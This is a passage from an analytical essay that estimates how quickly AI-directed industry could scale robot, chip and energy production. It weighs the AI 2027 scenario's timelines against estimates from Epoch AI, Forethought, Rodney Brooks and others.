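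This shows that final assembly can handle a lot of material quickly. But the factory gets steel, glass and many finished parts from elsewhere, and the calculation leaves out the mills, mines, suppliers and power stations needed to make them. A ton of car is also easier to make than a ton of machine tools or chip-making equipment. Binder's estimate is much better evidence for yearly doubling because it covers the whole supply chain.

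Living things can reproduce much faster than any factory. Some bacteria double within hours. A female fruit fly can lay up to 100 eggs a day, and each egg becomes an adult in a week, so in ideal conditions a population can double in about a day. A rat population takes around six weeks to double.

These examples show that physics allows complicated objects to copy themselves quickly. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) agrees, but considers them weak evidence about AI because nobody knows how far the analogy holds. Fruit flies also have low closure. They eat sugar that plants have already made, so their doubling time leaves out the slow work of collecting energy. Insects also don't have to produce steel, concrete or microchips. A detailed engineering design would be more convincing, but Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt that takes AI labour into account, Binder's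 design for a minimal solar power system that abundant robot labour could double within weeks.

### Experience curves

Forethought expects the doubling time to shrink as industry gains experience. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described a pattern now known as *Wright's law*, in which the cost per unit falls by about the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Each doubling cuts the cost by about 21% if it takes three doublings to halve it, or about 13% if it takes five.

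Lower costs speed up growth because the same output then buys more equipment. In the formula, halving the cost of the equipment doubles *Y*/*K*, which roughly doubles the growth rate. Forethought had no reliable data for robots, so it looked at other industries:

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Mostly electrical products | 2–5 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
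| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

It concludes that the number of robots will probably double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles.

The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy are per doubling of total research spending, while the rest are per doubling of units made. Using the research-based figures for robots assumes that robot research doubles each time the number of robots does, which Forethought thinks is roughly reasonable.

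Applying the range to a whole economy raises a bigger problem. According to Binder's figures, even free robots and free computing would raise the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85. For growth to speed up much more, buildings, machinery and metals would have to become cheaper too. Those industries have already made enormous quantities, so the total amount of steel ever made, for example, can't double in months as the number of humanoid robots can. Forethought acknowledges that one type of equipment with a worse experience curve could hold back everything else.

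Superintelligent AIs might learn more from each robot than human engineers do. If they learned ten times as much, they could reach a given cost after making a tenth as many robots. Each cost reduction would then come a little over three doublings of cumulative production earlier, but successive reductions would still be the same number of doublings apart.

Forethought also extends the curve to about 100 trillion humanoid robots, the most it thinks the Earth's energy supply could support and a billion times the number made so far. Along the way, the doubling time falls from a year to a few days in the cautious version, a few hours in the middle one and less than a second in the fastest. No factory can copy itself in less than a second, so at least the fastest curve must flatten long before that point.

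### Construction time and very small machines

Cheaper equipment helps less as growth speeds up, because new factories still take time to build. If equipment starts working only after a delay of *L* years, the growth rate *g* has to satisfy

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

where *a* is the growth rate without any delay. Faster growth makes the same delay more costly, since the rest of the economy has grown more by the time a factory opens. With a delay of six months, the results are:

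| Doubling time without the delay | Doubling time with it |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 16 months |
| 1 month | 3.4 months |
| 1 week | 1.9 months |

Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, which is very fast for a large plant. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so the average delay between their arrival and the start of production is about half the building time. Even so, large factories would have to be built in weeks for an economy of such factories to double every month.

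Very small machines could avoid this limit. If every part of a machine is half as long but moves at the same speed, each movement covers half the distance and takes half the time, so the smaller machine can copy itself twice as fast. A reader of the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applied this idea to a machine shop that reproduces itself. At a fifth of the normal size and running around the clock, the shop would double in about five weeks. Some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, doesn't follow this rule.

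In Forethought's final stage, machines are small enough to assemble objects on an atomic scale. Forethought treats days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time, since fruit flies and rats achieve that. Some readers thought this was too slow, because evolution doesn't necessarily produce the fastest possible design. Others expected a superintelligence to skip large robots and go straight to nanotechnology, or to grow robots from living tissue.

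The final stage is physically plausible, but none of these arguments shows how long it would take to develop. Small machines that reproduce would have to make, or direct the making of, everything in a modern economy, and nobody has built one that can do nearly that much. Epoch AI points out that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AIs might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Someone would have to do that work before the final stage could be given a date.

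### Could robots fill the world by 2030?

*AI 2027* has a million robots a month coming out of its factories at the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. Reaching a billion a year takes about 6.4 doublings. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and applies Forethought's range for how quickly growth accelerates:

| How growth accelerates | Time to a billion robots a year | Date |
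|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6.4 years | spring 2035 |
| Growth rate doubles every 5 doublings | 4.5 years | mid-2033 |
| Growth rate doubles every 3 doublings | 3.7 years | autumn 2032 |
| Growth rate doubles every doubling | 2.0 years | end of 2030 |

The scenario has to reach that point by early 2030, after roughly 14 months. If every doubling took the same time, each would have to take 2.2 months.

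A billion robots a year would still take up only a small part of the world's surface. If each robot and its share of the factories took up 100 square metres, a year's output would cover 100,000 square kilometres, about the area of South Korea. Covering a tenth of the ocean would take about 360 times as much, or another eight and a half doublings. To fit all 15 doublings into 14 months, each would have to take about four weeks.

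One set of assumptions leads to a billion robots a year by the spring of 2030. The first doubling takes seven or eight months, as in *AI 2027*, and the growth rate doubles with every doubling. But the last doubling before the billion then takes about five days, and if growth kept accelerating this way until a tenth of the ocean was covered, factories would have to copy themselves in about 20 minutes. Ordinary factories can't do that, even under a superintelligence's direction. The scenario's ending therefore depends on very small, fast-reproducing machines arriving by 2029, and *AI 2027* mentions such machines only as something that might eventually be possible.

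Sceptics of the scenario don't necessarily expect much slower growth than Binder does. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one participant expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion good robots. If growth starts from 10,000 robots, their number would have to double every 7 to 18 months. The larger disagreements are about when robots will be able to do the work, how many machines the growth starts from and whether each doubling is faster than the last.

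## Can robots do the work, and how quickly can they be made?

A robot economy needs robots skilled enough to do nearly every physical job, hardware that keeps working without constant repair, and factories that can make robots by the million. A shortfall in any one of these could limit growth even if the other two were in place. A skilled robot is little use, for example, if its elbow wears out in a week. By late 2026, robots were reliable at some single tasks, but there was little public evidence about how long humanoids last. Humanoid production was small but doubling about every six months.

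### How robots learn physical skills

Many of the leading robots run on *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Training usually starts with a person controlling the robot remotely, for example by moving a second pair of arms that it copies, and repeating a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times. The network learns to imitate recordings of these demonstrations. According to The Robot Report, the American company Physical Intelligence then has people correct the robot while it works, after which the robot improves by practising alone. This doubled the robot's speed at tasks such as assembling cardboard boxes and folding laundry it hadn't seen before.

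Companies also train one general model on many activities before teaching it a particular job. On a set of tasks that The Robot Report lists, robots without this general training succeeded 19% of the time. A general model from the company Generalist raised this to 64%, and its successor, described in Generalist's *GEN-1*, reached 99% with only one hour of robot data per task.

Training robots to do many kinds of work takes a lot of data, and data on physical action are scarce. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but hardly anyone had recorded the movements and forces involved in everyday work. Operating a robot by remote control produces only one hour of data per hour of work, so a thousand full-time operators would record about two million hours a year. Videos of people working are much easier to collect, and the robot makers Tesla and Figure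 AI have both bet on them, although a video doesn't show how hard someone is gripping.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots won't become dexterous if their training data leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In one experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped matches and took four times as long. Brooks also points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had spent decades developing ways to record and transmit them, and nobody has an equivalent technology for touch.

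The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, as one of Brooks's readers noted. The woman had learned to light matches using her sense of touch, which she then lost, whereas a robot can learn from the start with whatever sensors it has. Brooks replied to readers that his argument was about training on ordinary camera images alone. According to All About Industries, the hands of Figure's newest humanoid already have touch sensors and cameras in the palms.

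Robots have also done more with crude hands than Brooks expected. He cited a proposed "humanoid robot Olympics" of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out. Three months later, Physical Intelligence reported that it had solved a series of very difficult tasks in its own "Robot Olympics" by giving its latest model extra training. This is good evidence that better software can partly make up for a missing sense of touch, but it doesn't show that one robot can do all such tasks without training for each.

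### What the best robots did in 2026

The following results all come from the companies that made the robots or their software:

| Place | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist's tests | Packing blocks | Over 1,800 in a row without help |
| Generalist's tests | Folding T-shirts | 86 in a row without help |
| Laundry | Work with Physical Intelligence's model | No human control 92% of the time |
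| Warehouse | Packing orders | 165 items an hour |
| Garment factories | Separating pieces of fabric | 97% success with one type of fabric |
| Electronics factory | Not specified | 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error |
| Seat-belt factory | Tapping holes in metal parts | As little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker |

The laundry and warehouse figures come from RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), and the last three rows from Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

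A 99% success rate is less impressive in a factory than in a test. If a task takes 30 seconds, the robot fails about once every 50 minutes and someone has to step in. If a product needs 20 such steps, about 18% of products will have at least one failed step. Robots already do some tasks much more reliably than this. A robot that failed 1% of the time would have practically no chance of packing 1,800 blocks in a row, but a 42% chance of folding 86 T-shirts. The T-shirt result therefore doesn't establish even 99% reliability, especially since companies can choose which runs to publish.

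The laundry robot needed a person's help 8% of the time. One remote operator could therefore look after at most 12 such robots, and fewer in practice because several would sometimes need help at once. That would still save a lot of labour, but the number of operators would limit the number of robots.

Robots are worse at tasks they haven't practised, though this is improving. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports the first signs that a model can combine skills from different tasks to do something new. The model also got a new type of robot to fold laundry without any laundry data from that robot. Performance also depends heavily on instructions. In an early experiment with an air fryer, the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after a researcher spent half an hour rewording the task, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*.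 This suggests that smarter AIs could get more out of existing robots just by directing them better, since the robot's body and training were already good enough.

Homes are harder than factories because each one is different. TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025) reported that in April 2025 an earlier Physical Intelligence model succeeded at 50% to 80% of cleaning tasks in unfamiliar homes. In July 2026 Brooks, who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, wrote that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter. He added that nobody had shown a robot that could repeatedly help an elderly person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet.

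### How long the hardware lasts

The best-documented factory trial of a humanoid robot is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. They had to place parts to within 5 millimetres. The targets were to load all three parts in a cycle correctly in more than 99% of cycles, finish each cycle in 84 seconds and need no human intervention during a shift.

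Figure gives these targets but not how often the robots met them. At three parts per cycle, its total of 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, or roughly one every 150 seconds of running time. The robots may have spent much of that time waiting for other machines, so this doesn't prove that they were too slow. Figure also says there were few hardware failures, most often in the forearm, but doesn't give the average time between them.

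Conventional robot arms have a much longer record. Elite Robots (2026), which makes the arms Generalist used to collect data and test GEN-1, claims an average of 100,000 hours between failures, or over 11 years of continuous work. That figure is for an arm bolted in place, whereas a humanoid has many more joints and can fall over.

Humanoids are also dangerous when they fall. They balance by driving stiff legs with powerful motors, so a falling robot's legs can swing hard into anything nearby. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. This matters less in an automated factory, where people could stay out or the robots could have wheels. BMW Group is testing a wheeled humanoid to assemble batteries and make components at its Leipzig plant.

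### What people still do in automated factories

Even highly automated factories need people. Engineers work out the production process and install and adjust the machines. Technicians repair them, and other workers carry parts between machines or deal with anything unusual. Aitu, the company behind the fabric-handling robots, estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months, but its general manager told Xinhua that humanoids are "still unable to run an entire production flow without human involvement".

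Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, argues in the Asterisk discussion that robots could do most of the work in each job without replacing most of the workers, if the remaining work has to be done in many different places. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be at that mine for the other 1%. Lee also thinks much of the knowledge needed to run complicated machines exists only in workers' heads. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

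Ajeya Cotra, the other participant, replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AIs on this kind of knowledge, and that very capable AIs could work out much of it by trial and error. Both points are plausible, but an AI can only learn by trial and error as fast as the machines run. In a chip factory, it would also ruin expensive materials while it learned.

### How many robots the world makes

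Epoch AI estimated production and growth for five kinds of robot:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The growth in humanoid robots is the least reliable guide to future growth. A company can go from 500 robots to 1,000 by hiring a few more people, but going from 500,000 to a million requires new factories. Epoch AI also found that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots couldn't do much useful work. Four-legged robots are a better guide because companies already use them for inspection and security.

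Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports worldwide estimates of 19,100 and over 22,000, along with a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide, 5.3 times as many as a year earlier, according to *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (Gasgoo, 2026). The highest figure, over 40,000 from China, comes from another Chinese industry group's report, summarised in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). The groups may define "humanoid" differently.

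Production has roughly kept to its earlier trend. Doubling every six months from 16,000 in 2025 would give about 21,000 in the first half of 2026, close to the lower counts. IDC's figures imply doubling every five months. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Companies can therefore make humanoids in the tens of thousands, but these figures don't measure how many of the robots do productive work.

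### Gearboxes and new factories

The supply of precision *reducers*, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, is the main component limit on robot production. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer slows the rotation and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy arm. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers.

The world makes enough reducers, the gearboxes used in robot joints, for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if every other industry went without them. It makes about three million planetary reducers a year, which are used at six per robot in joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the thighs. It also makes about two million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows and used at four per robot. More dexterous hands could make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Epoch AI estimates that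 similar designs could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

Other parts are less scarce. Current supplies of torque sensors and precise position sensors would each be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of cameras, at seven billion a year, is effectively unlimited.

IDC's count for the first half of 2026 works out to about 50,000 humanoids a year, a tenth of the limit set by the supply of reducers. If production kept doubling every six months, it would reach that limit around the end of 2027. But reducer manufacturers can expand too. Reducers need precision of a few thousandths of a millimetre, which is much easier to achieve than the precision computer chips need. Epoch AI expects reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and thinks a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand suddenly becomes enormous.

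Epoch AI uses past production surges to estimate how quickly robot production could respond to such demand. Its examples include the wartime surges in tanks and fighter planes and newer cases, such as Western artillery shells after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Shell production had been flat and then grew 1.7-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose to 1.4 to 2.2 times its previous level. If production of four-legged robots sped up this much, it would double every five to eight months instead of every ten.

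The calculation for humanoids assumes that a surge in demand begins at the end of 2027, when the world makes about 200,000 a year. The wartime comparisons give 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's final estimate is lower because new factories take time to build. If cost is no constraint, a company can build a factory in six to nine months in China, but it typically needs at least two years in Western countries. Much of the first year would therefore go into adding capacity. Epoch AI considers 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

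Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. This is well within what the car industry already manages. The estimates assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out the effect of robots building more robots.

### Converting car factories

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gets a much larger number by assuming that car factories switch to making robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, that is 135 billion kilograms of machinery. If a humanoid weighs 80 kilograms and the converted factories produce half as much by weight as before, they could make

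135 billion × 0.5 / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year,

or roughly a billion. Todd thinks this might be possible in under five years. Without the car factories, it would take about 17 years to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion, even if production doubled every year.

Demand could support production on this scale if the robots were good enough. Todd assumes that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, so a thousandfold increase in output would reduce the price of a humanoid from $100,000 to about $10,000. If a robot at that price worked around the clock for three years, its hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour, excluding maintenance.

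Weight is probably a poor basis for estimating how many robots a car factory could make. Todd's figures imply that a factory could make about nine robots in place of each car. But Epoch AI estimates that a humanoid factory would produce about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, while car factories produce about 0.1 vehicles. At roughly one robot per car, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's estimate. Epoch AI's figure for robots is also uncertain because it relies heavily on one company's production target, but it is at least based on factory output instead of materials.

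Another objection, from a reader of Todd's post, is that final assembly rarely limits production. A car factory depends on several layers of suppliers, and a missing part can stop the whole line. The reader thinks humanoids are more like surgical robots and chip-making equipment than electric cars, because their many joints must fit precisely and each robot needs careful calibration. The reader expects going from laboratory models to mass production to take 20 years.

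Given AgiBot's 20,000 robots, the comparison with hand-built equipment looks too pessimistic. The point about suppliers is stronger, because building a billion humanoids a year to Epoch AI's design would take six billion planetary reducers. That is about 2,000 times current production, and a converted car factory doesn't make reducers.

### A million robots a month

In *AI 2027*, special economic zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 12 million requires a 750-fold increase, or about 9.6 doublings. Production would have to double every 4.4 months counting from the middle of 2025, or every 4.2 months starting from IDC's count for early 2026.

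These averages make the scenario look closer to current trends than it is, because most of the increase has to happen in 2028, after superintelligence arrives. If the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, as Epoch AI assumes, production must double about every two months during 2028 to reach the scenario's 12 million a year. If the six-month trend holds until then, production starts 2028 at over 500,000 a year and has to double every two and a half to three months. The scenario reaches 12 million a year two years before Epoch AI thinks 5 to 10 million is plausible.

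In *AI 2027*, superintelligences design a variety of robots, not just humanoids, to be better and cheaper to make than existing ones. Starting from the combined 2025 output of humanoids, four-legged robots and robotic arms, production would need to double only 4.2 times to reach 12 million a year. If drones and wheeled robots count as well, the world was already making four million a month, though most of the wheeled ones were vacuum cleaners. The scenario depends on how much work the robots can do, which a simple count doesn't measure.

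Simpler designs would also avoid some of the component limits. A machine on wheels doesn't need reducers for knees and ankles, and an arm bolted to a workbench doesn't need to balance. A superintelligence could choose the cheapest design for each job, though every new design needs its own tooling and testing. The superintelligence would also have to put car factories to use quickly. Making a million robots a month would take the equivalent of the entire American car industry if each robot replaced one car in production, or only about a tenth of it by Todd's weight-based estimate.

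### The case for decades

Sceptics think that getting from a working robot to mass use takes much longer than these production estimates suggest. In Asterisk, Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to at least 100 million good robots, and Lee doesn't think that prototype exists yet. An early version might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs every few days. Engineers would have to fix all of these problems before mass production made sense.

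Lee's example is Starship, a company whose small delivery robots drive along pavements at four miles an hour. When Lee saw them at a university, they seemed to work well and looked ready to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still uncommon, even though they apparently needed no major breakthrough. Lee suspects that repairs, the need for human help and low profits held them back.

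In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks says that even software typically takes 20 years or more to come into wide use, and that hardware takes longer. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis in 2012. In 2026, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Brooks says a technology takes more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the world economy.

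In 2025 Brooks thought the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. If Aitu's robots pay for themselves in 18 months, that forecast was too pessimistic, though the payback time is the company's own estimate for narrow tasks. Brooks also expects specialised robots with wheels, grippers and varying numbers of arms to do well. This fits the variety of robots in *AI 2027* much better than it fits Tesla's or Figure's plans, and Brooks's main disagreement with the scenario is about speed.

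Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, better AI could make tens of thousands of existing humanoid robots useful without new hardware. She thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AIs will be able to maintain and expand their own physical infrastructure without human labour. Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years below 10%, with a median estimate of 50 years.

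Lee and Cotra agree on what evidence would be informative. Lee would take a rapid increase in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, as a sign of being wrong. Cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them. Production of humanoids has since risen quickly, but Lee would also want to see lower costs and easier repairs, and there are few public figures on either.

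### What superintelligence could speed up

Most of the sceptics' examples come from a world in which human engineers solve one problem at a time and companies have to find customers. Superintelligent AIs could test designs in simulation, learn more from each hour of robot data and find ways to do a job with simple grippers. They could also diagnose faults and coordinate thousands of suppliers. Todd guesses that a superintelligence could expand production 2 to 10 times faster than was possible in the past.

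Applying this range to Lee's 10 to 20 years gives 1 to 10 years. In *AI 2027*, if robot output keeps doubling every seven or eight months after the end of 2028, the factories will have made 100 million robots by about early 2031. That is three years after superintelligence arrives, roughly three to seven times faster than Lee expects. Three years falls within Todd's range, but Lee's estimate starts from a working prototype, which the superintelligence in the scenario also has to develop.

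Training data would probably be the easiest shortage to overcome. A million robots working 20 hours a day would record 20 million hours of experience daily, ten times what a thousand human operators could record in a year. Data would be hardest to get at the beginning, when there are few robots to learn from and they are not yet useful enough to justify making many more. AIs that learn well from simulation or human video could shorten this stage.

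Other delays come from physical processes that thinking can't replace. Factories take time to build and equip, and making 20 times as many reducers requires more of the machines that cut precise gears, which have to be made first.

Durability tests are hard to shorten too. A robot that works continuously for five years runs for about 44,000 hours. A hundred gearboxes can together accumulate that many hours in 18 days, but that doesn't show how one gearbox behaves in its third year. Engineers can wear parts out faster with heavier loads or higher temperatures, though these tests may miss problems that develop slowly.

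The AIs might decide not to wait. In an economy that doubles every year, a robot that lasts only a year could still be worth making, especially if other robots can repair or recycle it. But if a hidden defect disabled millions of robots after six months, the factories would have to replace them before expanding further.

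## Can chips, energy and materials keep up, and who has to allow it?

A robot economy can grow only as fast as its supplies of chips, energy and materials, and someone has to fund and permit the growth. It needs chips to run both the robots and the AIs that design the next chips.

### The loop through hardware

In the hardware loop, better AIs design better chips, automated industry builds more plants to make them, and the new chips run more AIs. Chip research has paid off well in the past. Davidson estimated *r* for AI chips at about 5, so design should keep getting faster if AIs take it over. Manufacturing holds the loop back because a new design improves only the chips that plants make afterwards.

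*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement to *AI 2027* on computing power, counts chips in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard advanced AI chip of 2024. It forecast that the world would have 40 million of these at the end of 2026 and make another 60 million in 2027. If AIs designed a chip twice as powerful and every plant switched to it on 1 January 2027, the world would finish the year with 160 million instead of 100 million, an increase of only 60%, because the 40 million made earlier would be no faster.

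Dean expected a much smaller effect. In the forecast, automated design makes the average 2027 chip only about 9% better than the existing trend would, because chips are getting harder to improve and AI companies use most of their AI researchers on other problems.

### How an advanced chip is made

Engineers first lay out tens of billions of transistors and simulate the circuit. A fabrication plant then builds the circuit in layers on a *wafer*, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps. Finally, a packaging plant joins the processor to stacks of *high-bandwidth memory*, which supply data fast enough to keep it running.

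Several of these steps depend on very few companies. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that project the finest patterns. It shipped roughly 50 a year in the mid-2020s. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of advanced AI chips. SK Hynix, in South Korea, makes about 60% of high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung and Micron make nearly all the rest.

New plants are slow to build. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached full production there in late 2024. The next table gives rough times for each step and how much added intelligence might shorten them.

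| Step | Usual time | What smarter AIs could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip | 2–3 years | Nearly all of it | Waiting for test chips |
| Processing wafers | 3–4 months | Queues between machines, failed wafers | Depositing, baking and etching each layer |
| Packaging with memory | Several weeks | Scheduling, faulty connections | Stacking, bonding and testing |
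| Building a plant | 2–4 years | Planning, mistakes | Construction, delivery of machines |
| Building a lithography machine | A year or more | Fault-finding, coordinating suppliers | Polishing mirrors, assembly, calibration |

Superintelligent AIs could also get more chips from existing plants. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on a wafer, and Dean assumes that 28 of them work, so perfect manufacturing would roughly double output. Dean estimates that AI chips will use at most 40% of TSMC's most advanced capacity in 2027, so taking the rest from phones and laptops would multiply output by another 2.5. Together, the two changes would produce about five times as many AI chips without a new wafer plant, provided the supply of packaging and memory kept up.

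That is a little over two doublings, and neither change can happen twice. Further growth needs new plants and new machines. The world has roughly 300 extreme-ultraviolet machines, so doubling the number within a year would take about six times ASML's recent annual output. ASML's suppliers would have to expand first, including the German company Zeiss, which makes the machines' mirrors.

Growth in the chip supply may slow just when a takeoff needs more chips. In Dean's forecast, computing power grows 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with 1.35-fold from better chips and 1.65-fold from making more of them. After that, Dean expects a wafer shortage to cut the growth from making more chips to about 1.25-fold a year. Computing power would then double every 16 months instead of every 10. A hardware loop run by superintelligences might reverse this slowdown, but probably only after the several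 years it takes to equip a new generation of chip plants.

### AI 2027's figures for 2026

*AI 2027* gives headline figures for 2026 of 38 gigawatts (GW) of power for AI worldwide and $1 trillion of "global AI capex". The $1 trillion is labelled "cost of ownership of active compute", which means it covers all the AI hardware in use, whatever year companies bought it. The supplement gives $600 billion for spending in 2026 alone, and a lower power figure of 29 GW.

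| | *AI 2027* and its supplement | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | over 15 million |
| Power for AI, end of 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW |
| Power for AI, 2026 | 29 or 38 GW | about 60 GW by December, if it doubles again |
| Spending in 2026 | $600 billion | $957 billion by nine cloud companies, including non-AI spending |

The chip count comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The 30 GW figure comes from Epoch AI, which multiplies the rated power of all the AI chips sold by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. The world had slightly fewer chips than the supplement predicted, but more than twice as much power for each unit of computing, probably in large part because the two estimates include different amounts of overhead. The high power figure doesn't mean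 that AI companies have more computing power than the scenario gave them. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in February 2026 that the growth of computing power was mostly on pace, though they thought nobody had yet done a training run much larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a year earlier.

The 60 GW figure is an extrapolation using the rule of thumb in Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) that the power AI data centres require roughly doubles every year. It also measures capacity, and data centres rarely run at full power. The research firm Gartner forecast that data centres of every kind would use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, an average of 64 GW (Tom's Hardware, *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware*, 2026). Gartner doesn't expect AI servers to overtake conventional ones until 2027, so AI's share of the 2026 total would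 be less than half.

Spending is well ahead of the supplement's forecast, but some of the extra money is paying for higher prices. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports forecasts by the research firm TrendForce that AI server sales will rise from $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while the number shipped will rise by only 36%. The average server would therefore cost about 40% more. Part of that increase reflects more powerful servers, but TrendForce also blames shortages, especially of memory.

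TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 68% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47% in 2026. The 2027 share is hard to believe, because 68% of $1.5 trillion in capital spending is about $1 trillion, more than TrendForce expects all AI servers to sell for, memory included. But a severe memory shortage fits Dean's forecast that memory and packaging would limit the supply of chips before wafers did.

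### Getting enough electricity

Ostrovsky identifies connections to the electricity grid as the bottleneck for AI companies, many of which now generate their own power at their data centres, usually from natural gas. These companies then have to wait for equipment instead. By 2025, manufacturers of large gas turbines had sold several years of production in advance, and large transformers often took two to four years to arrive.

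On-site power can be built quickly. The AI company xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. But the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* uses satellite tracking to show that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage. One difficulty is that the load from AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of its rated maximum within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In *The $750 billion buildout* (2026), the consultancy Rystad Energy expects less than half of announced data-centre capacity to be built.

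Even so, individual sites have grown quickly. The largest draws about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI energy use* shows that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

AI companies can also outbid almost anyone for electricity. By Dean's figures for 2026, a 1 GW data centre holds about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which cost roughly $29 billion. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it at full power for four years costs about $3.5 billion. If the price of electricity doubled, the combined cost of chips and electricity would rise by only about 11%.

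Ostrovsky therefore expects American supply to keep up, even if AI data centres need 100 GW by 2030, nearly as much as all of American industry uses on average today. If data centres partly shut down when demand peaks, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the existing grid could supply another 76 GW. Gartner, by contrast, calls power a binding constraint. Both could be right, because high prices take a few years to bring more supply. A takeoff that lasts one year would have to rely largely on transformers and other power equipment already on order.

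### How many doublings are left?

An economy that doubles every year eventually reaches physical limits, however well it is managed. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), counting all fuels. According to Forethought, sunlight reaches the Earth at about 200,000 TW. That is 10,000 times humanity's current use, or about 13 doublings.

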